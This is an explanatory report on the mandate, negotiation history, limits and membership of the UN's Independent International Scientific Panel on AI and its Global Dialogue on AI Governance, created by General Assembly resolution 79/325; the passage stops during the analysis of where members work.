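# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance: mandate and likely influence

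## How the two bodies came about and how their influence can be judged

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) are two United Nations bodies that deal with non-military AI. The UN General Assembly established both in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of at most two days at which governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Panel presents its annual report there.

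Neither body can order a government or a company to do anything, so any influence they have depends on people with power over AI choosing to listen to them.

### What an Assembly resolution can do

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote. The Assembly has little power over them. It "may make recommendations" to members under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, but a state that disregards a recommendation breaks no law. The Assembly has real authority over the UN itself. It approves the budget, divides the expenses among the members and may set up the subsidiary organs it thinks necessary. It used this authority to create the Panel and the Dialogue, so it can require candidates for the Panel to declare their conflicts of interest but cannot require states to read the Panel's report, attend the Dialogue or act on either.

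Some Assembly resolutions acquire legal weight over time. In its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, the International Court of Justice relied heavily on the Assembly's 1960 declaration on independence for colonial peoples, which set out a principle about how states should behave. The founding resolution contains only instructions for running the two bodies and no comparable rule about AI, so a court would find little in it to rely on.

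States adopted the resolution by consensus, which proves little about their support for it. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, most resolutions pass without a vote once states have settled the text informally. Consensus means that no government cared enough to force a vote, but some may not intend to use the bodies they have created. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presented the consensus as a sign of broad international backing, but Spain had helped to lead the negotiations and had reason to see it that way.

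### From an advisory report to the founding resolution

The idea for the Panel and the Dialogue reached the General Assembly through a group of experts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, and in October 2023 he convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. The UN chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024.

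Its first recommendation was an independent scientific panel, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation as precedents. The panel would publish a yearly survey of what AI can do and where scientists agree, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. The second was a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments would compare their practices, discuss the panel's reports, and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their agencies. The Assembly later kept the yearly report but cut the dialogue to one meeting a year and left incident sharing out of the founding resolution.

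The advisory body released its report on 19 September 2024, as the United Nations announced that day. Three days later, member states in the UN General Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (2024), with an agreement on digital cooperation, the Global Digital Compact, as an annex. In the Compact's objective on AI, which the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) reproduces in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, states committed to establish the Panel and start the Dialogue. The Compact is a political promise, with the same legal standing as the resolution it is annexed to.

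Shortly before its adoption, Russia and several other states proposed an amendment on non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and the primacy of talks between governments. According to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024), the amendment would in effect have reduced the role of civil society and business, and it failed when the Assembly decided not to act on it.

Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on how the two bodies would work. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* begins with a first consultation on 17 January 2025 and runs through a first full draft in March to a fourth revision on 17 July. One of the contentious points was what the Dialogue should lead to. A civil society alliance compared the drafts in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025):

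- The June draft foresaw a General Assembly resolution on AI governance.
- The July draft replaced this with a declaration, which governments would negotiate under the diplomats leading the review of the Compact.
- The text of 26 August asks for less again. The two chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas. These will serve as an input to the review of the Compact, at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

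The resolution foreseen in June would not have been binding, but negotiators still gave it up. This suggests that some governments were wary of any joint text on AI governance, binding or not. The same wariness could limit what they accept in 2027.

IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, reported that the Dialogue was formally launched on 25 September 2025, during the Assembly's high-level week, and that the Secretary-General also opened the call for Panel candidates. The Dialogue's first full meeting followed in Geneva in 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU had held a separate event with a similar name, the "AI Governance Dialogue", at the previous year's summit on 10 July 2025, almost seven weeks before the founding resolution. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) lists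 ten points from that discussion. The ITU suggested them as possible material for the UN's Dialogue, but the Assembly had no part in the ITU's event.

### Few builders, many absent governments

Two separate problems led to the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue. A few firms in two countries build the most capable AI, and most governments have had no part in the main talks on how to govern it.

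The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compiled figures on who holds AI computing power and who produces notable models in its preliminary report of July 2026. The United States holds 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. Stanford University's AI Index counts 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, so the two leading countries account for 88% of the total. Private firms produced 91% of these models.

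The computing shares are less precise than they look. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who searched public sources for systems that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when they started up. They found about 500 from 2019 to early 2025. By their own estimate, these account for only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they believe the division between countries is broadly representative. They also recorded where the machines are located, but a firm in one country can rent a machine in another. The shares date from March 2025, and the performance of the leading systems was doubling every nine months, so almost two doubling periods had passed when the Panel published them. These limitations cast little doubt on the order of the countries, but they mean that 75% is not a precise measure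 of American control.

Ownership has also shifted towards companies, whose share of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The Panel judges that this leaves many decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities to private firms. Private spending on research and development is also concentrated, with 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounting for 40% of the world total, according to UN Geneva (2025).

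The figure usually given for countries outside the major discussions on AI governance is 118. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made this count in 2024. The Panel credits it to the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, which repeated it in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025). The advisory body picked seven initiatives from outside the UN, dating from 2019 to 2024: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 118 had joined none, and they include 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group. Every country in the group of Western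 European and similar states had joined at least one.

The number therefore measures membership in a particular set of groups, several of which were never open to every country. It leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and anything after the Seoul summit. A country among the 118 may well have its own AI law or have joined a later declaration. The count is still a sound rough measure of which countries were involved as the first international texts took shape. It is consistent with *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), which finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important talks.

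The Dialogue directly addresses the problem of absence, since every member state may attend. It does much less about concentration. Attending a meeting in Geneva gives a small country no power over a company in California or Hangzhou, and UNCTAD points out that large technology firms have less need to cooperate with small countries than with governments that control large markets. The Panel may help by giving officials without technical staff an assessment that no developer wrote, though they would still need a way to act on it.

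### Uptake, commitment and changed conduct

With no power to compel, the two bodies can have influence of three kinds, and claims about "impact" often blur them.

Uptake means that others cite or use a body's work, as when an official copies the Panel's computing figures into a briefing for parliament. It is the easiest kind of influence to find because it leaves a footnote, but it may not change anything.

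Commitment means that an actor promises something because of the body's work. For example, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) might read a Panel paper on child safety and pledge to publish the results of its own child-safety tests. Breaking the pledge would harm the company, at least in reputation, but it may still do so. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote of AI governance in general that compliance is often voluntary and that "practice belies rhetoric".

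Changed conduct means that an actor does something it would not otherwise have done. For example, the same developer might find a fault in those tests and hold back a finished model for two months, when without the Panel's paper it would have released the model on schedule. Conduct can change without a prior public promise, so a lack of pledges does not prove that it stayed the same.

The words "would not otherwise have done" make changed conduct much harder to show. A developer that delays a model after reading a Panel paper may have already planned the delay, or may have delayed because a new law required the tests or a rival's scandal frightened the board. Crediting the Panel requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the paper.

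The advisory body that recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue probably made the Panel more likely and shaped some of its features, but it is unclear whether the Assembly would have created something similar without it. The Assembly created both bodies within a year of the recommendation. However, states adopted the Compact three days after the advisory body's final report came out, so the negotiators can hardly have taken the idea from the published text. They may have drawn on the advisory body's interim report of December 2023, its consultations, or other people's proposals. Natorski cites a 2023 survey that had already found 47 proposals for international AI institutions, some of them meant to build scientific consensus.

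The Panel's influence has to be judged from indirect evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A company's plans from before a report show what it already intended to do. The behaviour of other companies that faced the same laws and market pressures but ignored the report shows what those pressures produce on their own. If a measure appears first in a Panel paper and then, in the same unusual form, in a company's safety policy, that is better evidence of influence than a general move towards more testing. An actor's own account of its reasons is the least reliable evidence, because crediting the UN is easy and can be good publicity.

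It is also possible to underestimate the Panel's influence. A government that drops a bad idea after reading the Panel's work may leave no public trace of having considered it. The Panel published its first report in July 2026, and governments and companies often need more than five months to turn a scientific finding into a law or a safety policy. If no conduct had changed by December 2026, that would be weak evidence that none ever will.

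## What the founding resolution allows and leaves out

Resolution 79/325 is four pages long, with a short preamble and twelve numbered paragraphs. Three paragraphs set up the Panel, five set up the Dialogue, and the last four deal with UN agencies, staff support, donations and renewal. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on fuller principles for the Panel and settled for a vague text out of political expediency. He represented one side in the talks, but earlier drafts were more detailed, which supports his account.

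### What the Panel does in a year

Under paragraph 1 of the UN General Assembly resolution, the Panel issues assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. This is essentially a literature review, in which members judge how strong the published evidence is and describe where scientists agree and disagree. They produce one summary report a year.

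The Panel may also write thematic briefs, which are short assessments of a single issue. The resolution calls for one annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", which could mean that the briefs are chapters of the report. The Panel takes the broader view that they are additional to it, and plans to issue them as pressing issues arise instead of waiting for the next annual report. Possible subjects include child safety, the environment, and whether existing governance instruments work. Oweke cautions that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The resolution sets no standard of review for either.

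The Panel's members choose the subjects of the briefs, though governments can make suggestions. The European Union proposed nine subjects, including cybersecurity and malicious use of AI by non-state actors, when the Panel's Co-Chairs first met the Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Panel has since written that it is ready to take on new tasks "as set by Member States". This offer is voluntary, because the resolution gives states no right to set the Panel tasks.

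The resolution allows up to two such meetings a year, at which the Co-Chairs report on the Panel's work and "hear views". The June meeting came twelve days before the Panel published its first report, too late for governments to change it much. Speakers for groups of states had five minutes each, and speakers for single states had three. Governments can use these meetings to question the Panel's priorities, but they do not vote on what it writes.

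Under paragraph 1, the Panel may also form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its members elect up to three Vice-Chairs and two Co-Chairs, of whom one must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Governments therefore have no direct say in who leads it.

### What the Panel cannot investigate

The Panel has no mandate for original research. An early outline of the resolution, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), would have let it "initiate targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacity. The outline also included horizon scanning (a systematic search for developments that may matter later) and early warnings about fast-moving technologies. The first full draft, as quoted in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), had the Panel looking for biases in AI models. None of these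 tasks is in the draft of 4 June or in any later one.

Some of the deletions had little practical effect. Both early texts listed the "capabilities" of AI among the things to assess. The final one does not, but the Panel still covered them at length in its first report, and it is hard to describe a technology's risks without saying what it can do. The United Nations' *FAQ* still describes the Panel as an early-warning system, and the Panel could serve as one through its briefs.

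However, the Panel can't warn of a risk before it has evidence of it. The resolution gives it no access to companies' unpublished data and no power to compel answers. Suppose a developer finds in January, during its own tests, that a new model gives useful help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, and publishes the results in June. Before June, the Panel may ask for the results, since it can consult outside experts, but the developer may decline. If the developer never publishes them, the Panel may not know they exist.

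This limits the Panel most on the most capable models, where it would be most useful, because private firms produce nearly all of them and so hold much of the evidence about them. A government can learn something from the Panel about how common a published fault is across many models, but to find out whether one company's next model is safe, it will have to ask the company or an evaluator the company has given access.

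### Findings without recommendations

The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could report, for example, that developers who tested their models before release found more faults than those who tested afterwards, but it could not conclude that governments should make such tests compulsory. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators added "non-prescriptive" only in the draft of 4 June 2025.

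Ten months after adopting this rule, some governments were nonetheless asking for recommendations. At the meeting of 19 June 2026, Uruguay asked on behalf of the Group of 77 and China whether the report would contain concrete ones, including some relevant to developing countries. Brazil also expected recommendations based on evidence. The European Union asked how the Panel would tell states that its findings called for a response without overstepping its mandate.

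In its first report, the Panel came close to recommending policy. It described platforms for dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists as "critical", said that "more sustained processes are needed", and named a UN-based platform as "one promising option". A reader could easily take this as advice to strengthen the UN's own Dialogue.

The rule makes it easier for forty people from countries with very different policies to agree, because they only have to settle what the evidence is, not what to do about it. It also means a government cannot dismiss the report as an attempt to write its laws. But readers must work out for themselves what the evidence means for policy. A large ministry with its own AI specialists can do that, while the small states with the most to gain from a free and independent assessment are often the least able to, which probably explains why developing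 countries asked for recommendations.

### Procedures that the Panel had to invent

The resolution contains no rules of procedure for the Panel and no process for adopting any. Oweke contrasts this with the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, where a plenary of all member states decides the rules. Paragraph 1 does not cover how members settle disagreements, who reviews drafts, or how to replace a member who resigns.

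The members have had to work out their own procedures. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the two Co-Chairs, told the Assembly that they had formed seven working groups, each with a volunteer to keep it on schedule. Members could attend other groups' meetings and read their drafts. A smaller team, with at least one volunteer from every group, handled urgent editing. The first report rests on "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it.

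This freedom helped the Panel to work quickly. Its members took up their posts in February 2026 and published in July, and 193 governments would probably not have agreed on a rulebook in that time. The lack of agreed rules will become a weakness when the Panel publishes a finding that a powerful government dislikes. That government can object that the Panel followed no agreed procedure, and the Panel will be able to cite only its own working habits in reply. The Panel could reduce this risk by publishing its rules before a dispute begins.

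Governments also have no formal part in approving the Panel's reports. During the negotiations, Oweke writes, developing countries wanted states to have a limited way to give the Panel administrative guidance, while richer countries firmly opposed any route for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed. Delegations therefore cannot soften findings about their own countries' companies, but they also have not agreed to those findings, so a minister who ignores them breaks no earlier agreement.

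The resolution encourages only UN bodies to use the Panel's work, and makes no similar request of governments or companies. Paragraph 9 "encourages" the UN's agencies, funds and programmes to consider what the Panel and the Dialogue produce when helping countries build capacity in AI. For example, a UN agency that trains officials could use the Panel's findings in its courses. The resolution does more to promote this use within the UN than any other form of influence.

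### Membership rules and the changes of summer 2025

Under paragraph 3, the Secretary-General publishes an open call with criteria and recommends 40 people for the 40 seats, and the Assembly appoints them. The draft of 15 May 2025 provided for an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people, ten chosen through the member states and ten by the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Negotiators dropped the committee in June.

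Civil society groups disliked the change. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) criticised the new process as too dominated by states, although the Secretary-General would draw up the list. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say. On the day of adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) recalled that it had sought "meaningful participation in nomination processes". It got one phrase, which requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". Similar wording appeared in both June drafts, was missing from the July draft, and returned in August. It entitles governments' candidates to consideration but does not reserve seats for them.

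Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists many of the other changes negotiators made between the two June drafts.

| Provision | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | Final, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Exchanges with the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
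| Limit on Panel members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees | No rule | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Non-military limit | Mentioned only in describing the Compact | Covers the resolution | Also covers the activities of both bodies | As on 17 July |
| Text on AI governance | A chapter in the Compact review | A separate Assembly resolution | A declaration | Common understandings |

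Disclosure became mandatory during drafting, but its wording became looser. The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June only encouraged candidates to declare their interests, though it referred to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. From 24 June, the text required candidates to declare "all conflicts of interest" but dropped the three adjectives. The final wording still covers financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it names nobody to check them or to act on a serious conflict. Paragraph 11 does require voluntary donations to the two bodies to be public.

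The limit of two members per nationality matters because so few countries build the most capable AI. Under it, the United States and China can together hold at most four of the 40 seats. The July draft in the UN General Assembly limited members only by affiliation, which would have stopped one company or university from filling several seats but would not have stopped one country from doing so. The final text has both limits.

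The resolution allows up to two exchanges a year with the Assembly, whereas the draft of 4 June guaranteed one. The increase is smaller than it looks, because two is only a maximum and the May draft had already provided for two reports a year, to a special "Plenary on AI" that negotiators later dropped.

These revisions took longer than the organisers had planned. In a letter of 4 June published by the United Nations (2025), the diplomats leading the talks wrote that they hoped to start a silence procedure, in which a text is accepted unless a state objects by a deadline, soon after a consultation on 11 June. They needed two more drafts first. On 17 July, Chan Valverde (2025), Costa Rica's ambassador, and her Spanish colleague gave states until 1 p.m. the next day to object to the fourth revision. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) has a fifth revision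 attached, dated 1 August, so at least one government had probably objected.

### The exclusion of military AI

The preamble limits the resolution, and the activities of both bodies, to "the non-military domain". Negotiators made this limit stricter in two steps. In the 4 June draft, the phrase appeared only in a description of the Global Digital Compact, so the Panel could have argued that it did not restrict the Panel's own studies. The 24 June draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, which "does not touch" the development or military use of AI. The July draft extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the General Assembly kept that wording.

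The resolution does not define "military", which is a serious omission because the same general-purpose AI model can help a hospital write letters and an army plan an attack. Global Partners Digital warned in June 2025 that the limit to non-military AI could exclude many such dual-use systems, including some with clear consequences for human rights. How much the limit excludes depends largely on how the Panel interprets it.

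In its first report, the Panel left out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons. It also excluded chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain". The report lists malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors among the questions on which the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions. The Panel noted studies in which AI progressively reduces the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but added that scientists still poorly understand how large the risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

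The Panel therefore decides what is within its scope by who is acting. It covers a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to make a pathogen, but not a government laboratory that does the same for a weapons programme. This is a reasonable way to follow the instruction, and it excludes less than one might expect, because a test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen gives the same result whoever later uses the model. The Panel can discuss such a test as evidence about terrorists, but it cannot assess what a state could do with the same model and far better laboratories.

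Other cases are harder to classify as civilian or military. A cyberattack by a criminal gang is clearly civilian and one by an army unit is clearly military, but one by an intelligence service might count as either. The resolution does not specify who decides, so the Panel has to judge for itself and risk a complaint from the government concerned.

States discuss military AI in other venues, and *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the main ones. A group of governmental experts has worked on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its current mandate ends in 2026. The General Assembly held two days of informal consultations on these weapons in May 2025, in which 96 states took part, and agreed to hold exchanges in 2026 on military AI more broadly. Bruun and colleagues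 found that many of these conversations were still about terminology and the main concerns, and had not reached concrete measures. The exclusion therefore leaves military questions to talks that have made slow progress, and a model with both civilian and military users falls partly under each process.

### Two days and seven subjects

Paragraph 4 lists seven subjects for the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
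- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to high-performance computing and related skills
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- how well different countries' approaches to AI governance fit together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

Negotiators added the last subject on 24 June 2025, when they also expanded the item on capacity from two words to a long clause. Both changes fit the Dialogue's stated purpose of helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. Safety comes first in the list, but the resolution does not mention frontier developers, the most capable models or the possibility of losing control of an AI system. The two Co-Chairs of each Dialogue choose its main topics, so they could include any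 of these under safety or human oversight.

Time is a tighter constraint, because the organisers have two days for a plenary open to all stakeholders, a segment for senior government representatives, the Panel's presentation and thematic discussions. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first meeting, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If each spoke for three minutes, the statements alone would take more than eight hours.

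Companies may attend the Dialogue but do not have to, and those that attend do not have to answer questions. The two Co-Chairs, both diplomats, write a summary of each Dialogue, which states do not negotiate or adopt. The summary can record, for example, that many delegations wanted developers to report serious incidents. Governments that disagreed can ignore this without breaking a commitment.

### The text that states must try to agree

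Paragraph 8 requires one further step in 2027, consultations among governments on common understandings. This is the only part of the resolution that requires states to try to agree on the content of AI governance. On 16 October 2026 the President of the Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. Both are their countries' permanent representatives to the UN.

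The Co-Chairs must hold the consultations, but governments are not required to reach agreement. Paragraph 8 sets no deadline or voting rule and has no provision for what happens if they do not. If the Co-Chairs seek consensus, as is usual at the UN, a single determined government can delay or weaken the text.

The Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about four months before the opening of the Assembly session that will review the Compact, although the UN's FAQ describes the Dialogue as coinciding with the review. The Co-Chairs must take into account the summaries of "the previous Dialogues". Read literally, the plural includes the 2027 summary as well as the 2026 one, so the Co-Chairs would have to finish after the May meeting, though they could begin talks well before it.

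CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* identified paragraph 8 as the main substantive change in July 2025. The paragraph then provided for a declaration "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders", so a frontier developer could have signed it and made a public commitment alongside governments. The final text still allows stakeholders to contribute to the consultations but no longer invites them to endorse the result. Of the changes made that summer, this one may have most reduced the process's direct influence over companies, although a company could always have refused to sign.

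The compromise fell between two sets of demands. The Group of 77 and China had sought "a clear outcome for the dialogue", while Global Partners Digital had urged negotiators to avoid texts negotiated only by states, for fear of losing other participants' voices. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union had consistently stressed the Panel's independence and the participation of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue. Paragraph 8 provides for an attempt at an agreed outcome, as the developing countries wanted, and gives other groups a right to be heard. Governments that have to agree on wording will end up negotiating it, despite the change from "negotiations" in July to "consultations" in August.

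The common understandings will not be binding. They will go into the review of the Compact and into unspecified "further discussions", and the governments at the review may build on them or set them aside.

The understandings could still matter more than a Co-Chairs' summary, because each government will have accepted the words. How much they matter will depend on how specific they are. If governments agree to tell one another about serious AI incidents within 30 days, anyone can later check who did so. An understanding that sharing information is important would contain no commitment that anyone could check. Vague wording is also the easiest way to bring in a reluctant state, so the need for consensus will push the Co-Chairs towards it.

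### When the mandates could end

The resolution combines fixed terms for people with an uncertain future for the bodies they serve on. The main dates are:

- 3–4 May 2027: the second Dialogue meets in New York, and the Panel presents its next annual report.
- September 2027: the Assembly's 82nd session opens. During this session, which lasts a year, states review the Compact and may reconsider both bodies.
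- 11 February 2029: the Panel members' terms end, three years after they began, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington.

The Assembly could therefore change or end the Panel while its members still have more than a year to serve. Under paragraph 12, it "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the terms of reference during the review. The draft of 4 June had made a review compulsory. The final version allows the Assembly to do nothing, but its mention of "continuation" suggests that some governments regarded the arrangement as provisional. The Group of 77 had asked for continuity but did not get a guarantee of it.

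If the Assembly takes no decision, the Panel will probably continue, because the resolution sets no expiry date and the UN describes the Panel as a "standing" mechanism. The UN would still need to issue a new call for candidates and appoint members before February 2029.

It is less clear how long the Dialogue will continue. Paragraph 5 provides for it to meet "annually", alternating between Geneva and New York, but paragraph 6 names venues only for 2026 and 2027. This could mean that the Dialogue is a permanent yearly event and paragraph 6 only settles where the first two meetings take place. It could also mean that states have approved only those two meetings, so the Dialogue has a mandate for just one more, in May 2027, unless the Assembly renews it. The UN's descriptions do not settle the question, since its page on the Dialogue refers to a meeting "each year" but its FAQ lists no session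 after 2027.

The broader reading fits the text better. According to paragraph 6, the Dialogue will "initially" meet in these two places, which implies later meetings elsewhere. A rule about alternating between two cities would also be strange for an event that visits each of them once. The Panel must also present its annual report at the Dialogue. Its members serve until 2029, so they should produce a report in 2028. On the narrower reading, there would be no Dialogue at which to present it.

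The narrower reading still points to a practical risk. If the venue keeps alternating, the 2028 Dialogue would be held in Geneva, but the resolution does not name a conference for it to accompany. Somebody has to choose one and find the staff and money, and paragraph 10 provides for staff support only "within existing resources". A government that wants the Dialogue to end may be able to stop it without winning a vote to abolish it, by keeping the others from agreeing on these arrangements.

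Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel's first full annual report would come in 2027, so the members will present it a few months before governments may decide whether to keep the Panel. A useful report could win the Panel supporters, but the timing also gives members a reason to avoid angering large states. The resolution's only safeguard against this pressure is that members serve in a personal capacity.

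## Who was chosen for the Panel and how balanced it is

The resolution leaves the Panel's subjects, procedures and conclusions largely to its members, so who they are matters a great deal. The 40 members, 19 of them women, come from 37 countries. Western countries have a larger share of the seats than of the world's countries or population. More than half of the members work in the West, including at least four of the eight Africans.

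### From open call to appointment

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to fill in an online form and email a CV of at most three pages, in English. The call covered AI research, including safety, its uses in fields such as health and agriculture, and related subjects such as ethics, law and economic impact. Members are unpaid, which may have favoured people whose employers would let them do the work in paid hours.

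The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. The ITU, UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the candidates, as Guterres wrote in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. According to the United Nations, the main criterion was expertise in AI and related fields. The selection also considered discipline, region, gender, level of development and nominations from governments. Governments backed at least two of the successful candidates. Mexico told the Assembly that it had supported the nomination of the computer scientist Carlos Coello Coello, and Ukraine described Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation, as Russia's nominee.

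Guterres sent his list of 40 names to the General Assembly on 4 February 2026. Eight days later the Assembly held a recorded vote on it at the request of the United States, which objects to the UN having any authority over AI. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia (AP, 2026).

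States had to accept or reject the list of 40 members as a whole. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank, so it abstained on the entire list. The procedure stops hostile governments from voting off individual members, but it also means that the Assembly did not examine each member's suitability separately.

The remaining 72 member states did not vote. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion article by a former employee of the UN's nuclear agency, notes that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent, and suggests that absence often signals quiet dissatisfaction. But small missions may also miss votes because they have few diplomats and many meetings to cover. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, had endorsed the list on their behalf just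 before the vote. The absences are poor evidence of opposition, though they show that many of the countries the Panel should help most did not take part in appointing it.

The members first met on 3 March, online, and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, the founder of the AI research institute Mila and co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. She is a professor at Columbia University and campaigns for press freedom and reliable information. The Co-Chairs come from a developed and a developing country, as the resolution requires. They also have different expertise, since Bengio has spent his career building and studying AI systems while Ressa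 has reported on how digital platforms affect public life.

### The count by nationality

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives one nationality for each member. The table below sorts the members into the five regional groups the UN uses for elections and compares each group's share of the seats with three other shares. For elections, the Western European and Others group includes Israel and Türkiye, which are full members, and the United States, which is formally only an observer. The population shares are approximate figures for the mid-2020s.

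| Regional group | Seats | Share of seats | Share of UN member states | Share of world population | Share of leading AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% | 12% | 75–85% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 57% | 15–25% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% | 19% | At most 10% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 8% | At most 10% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 12% | 4% | At most 10% |

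The last column contains ranges because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives separate computing figures only for the United States, China and everyone else. The 10% attributed to everyone else could belong to any of the five groups.

Whether the Panel looks balanced depends on whether its seats are compared with each region's number of states or its population. The Western group has 15 of the 40 seats. Allocating seats by number of states would give it six, and allocating them by population would give it about five. Asia-Pacific would have about 23 seats by population. It is by far the most under-represented group on that measure, mainly because of the limit of two members per nationality. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people and three seats. Africa has fewer seats than it would by number of states, but almost exactly as many as it would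 by population.

Comparing seats with computing power gives a completely different result. The United States and China have two members each, which gives them 10% of the seats, but they hold 90% of the computing power. A Panel that matched the computing shares would have 30 American and six Chinese members, which would defeat the purpose of a body meant to inform all 193 member states. The gap still matters for the Panel's influence because the two governments with the most control over frontier developers least need a UN panel to tell them about AI. The United States did not vote for the list of members, even though it included the maximum number of Americans.

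Nationality is also a poor guide to which members know how frontier developers work. The two Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and the use of AI in science, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor of linguistics and computer science. Members from Germany, France and Italy work for Meta, Google DeepMind and Salesforce, and probably know more than either American about how large American technology companies work internally. One of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs a research laboratory in Zhejiang.

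### Where the members work

Many members left their own countries to study or work, so counting them by workplace gives a different regional balance. The biographies, and AP's description of the Chinese member Haitao Song as a dean in Shanghai, show which regional group 35 of the 40 members work in. Of these, 21 work in the Western group, seven in Asia-Pacific, three in Africa, two in Latin America and two in Eastern Europe.

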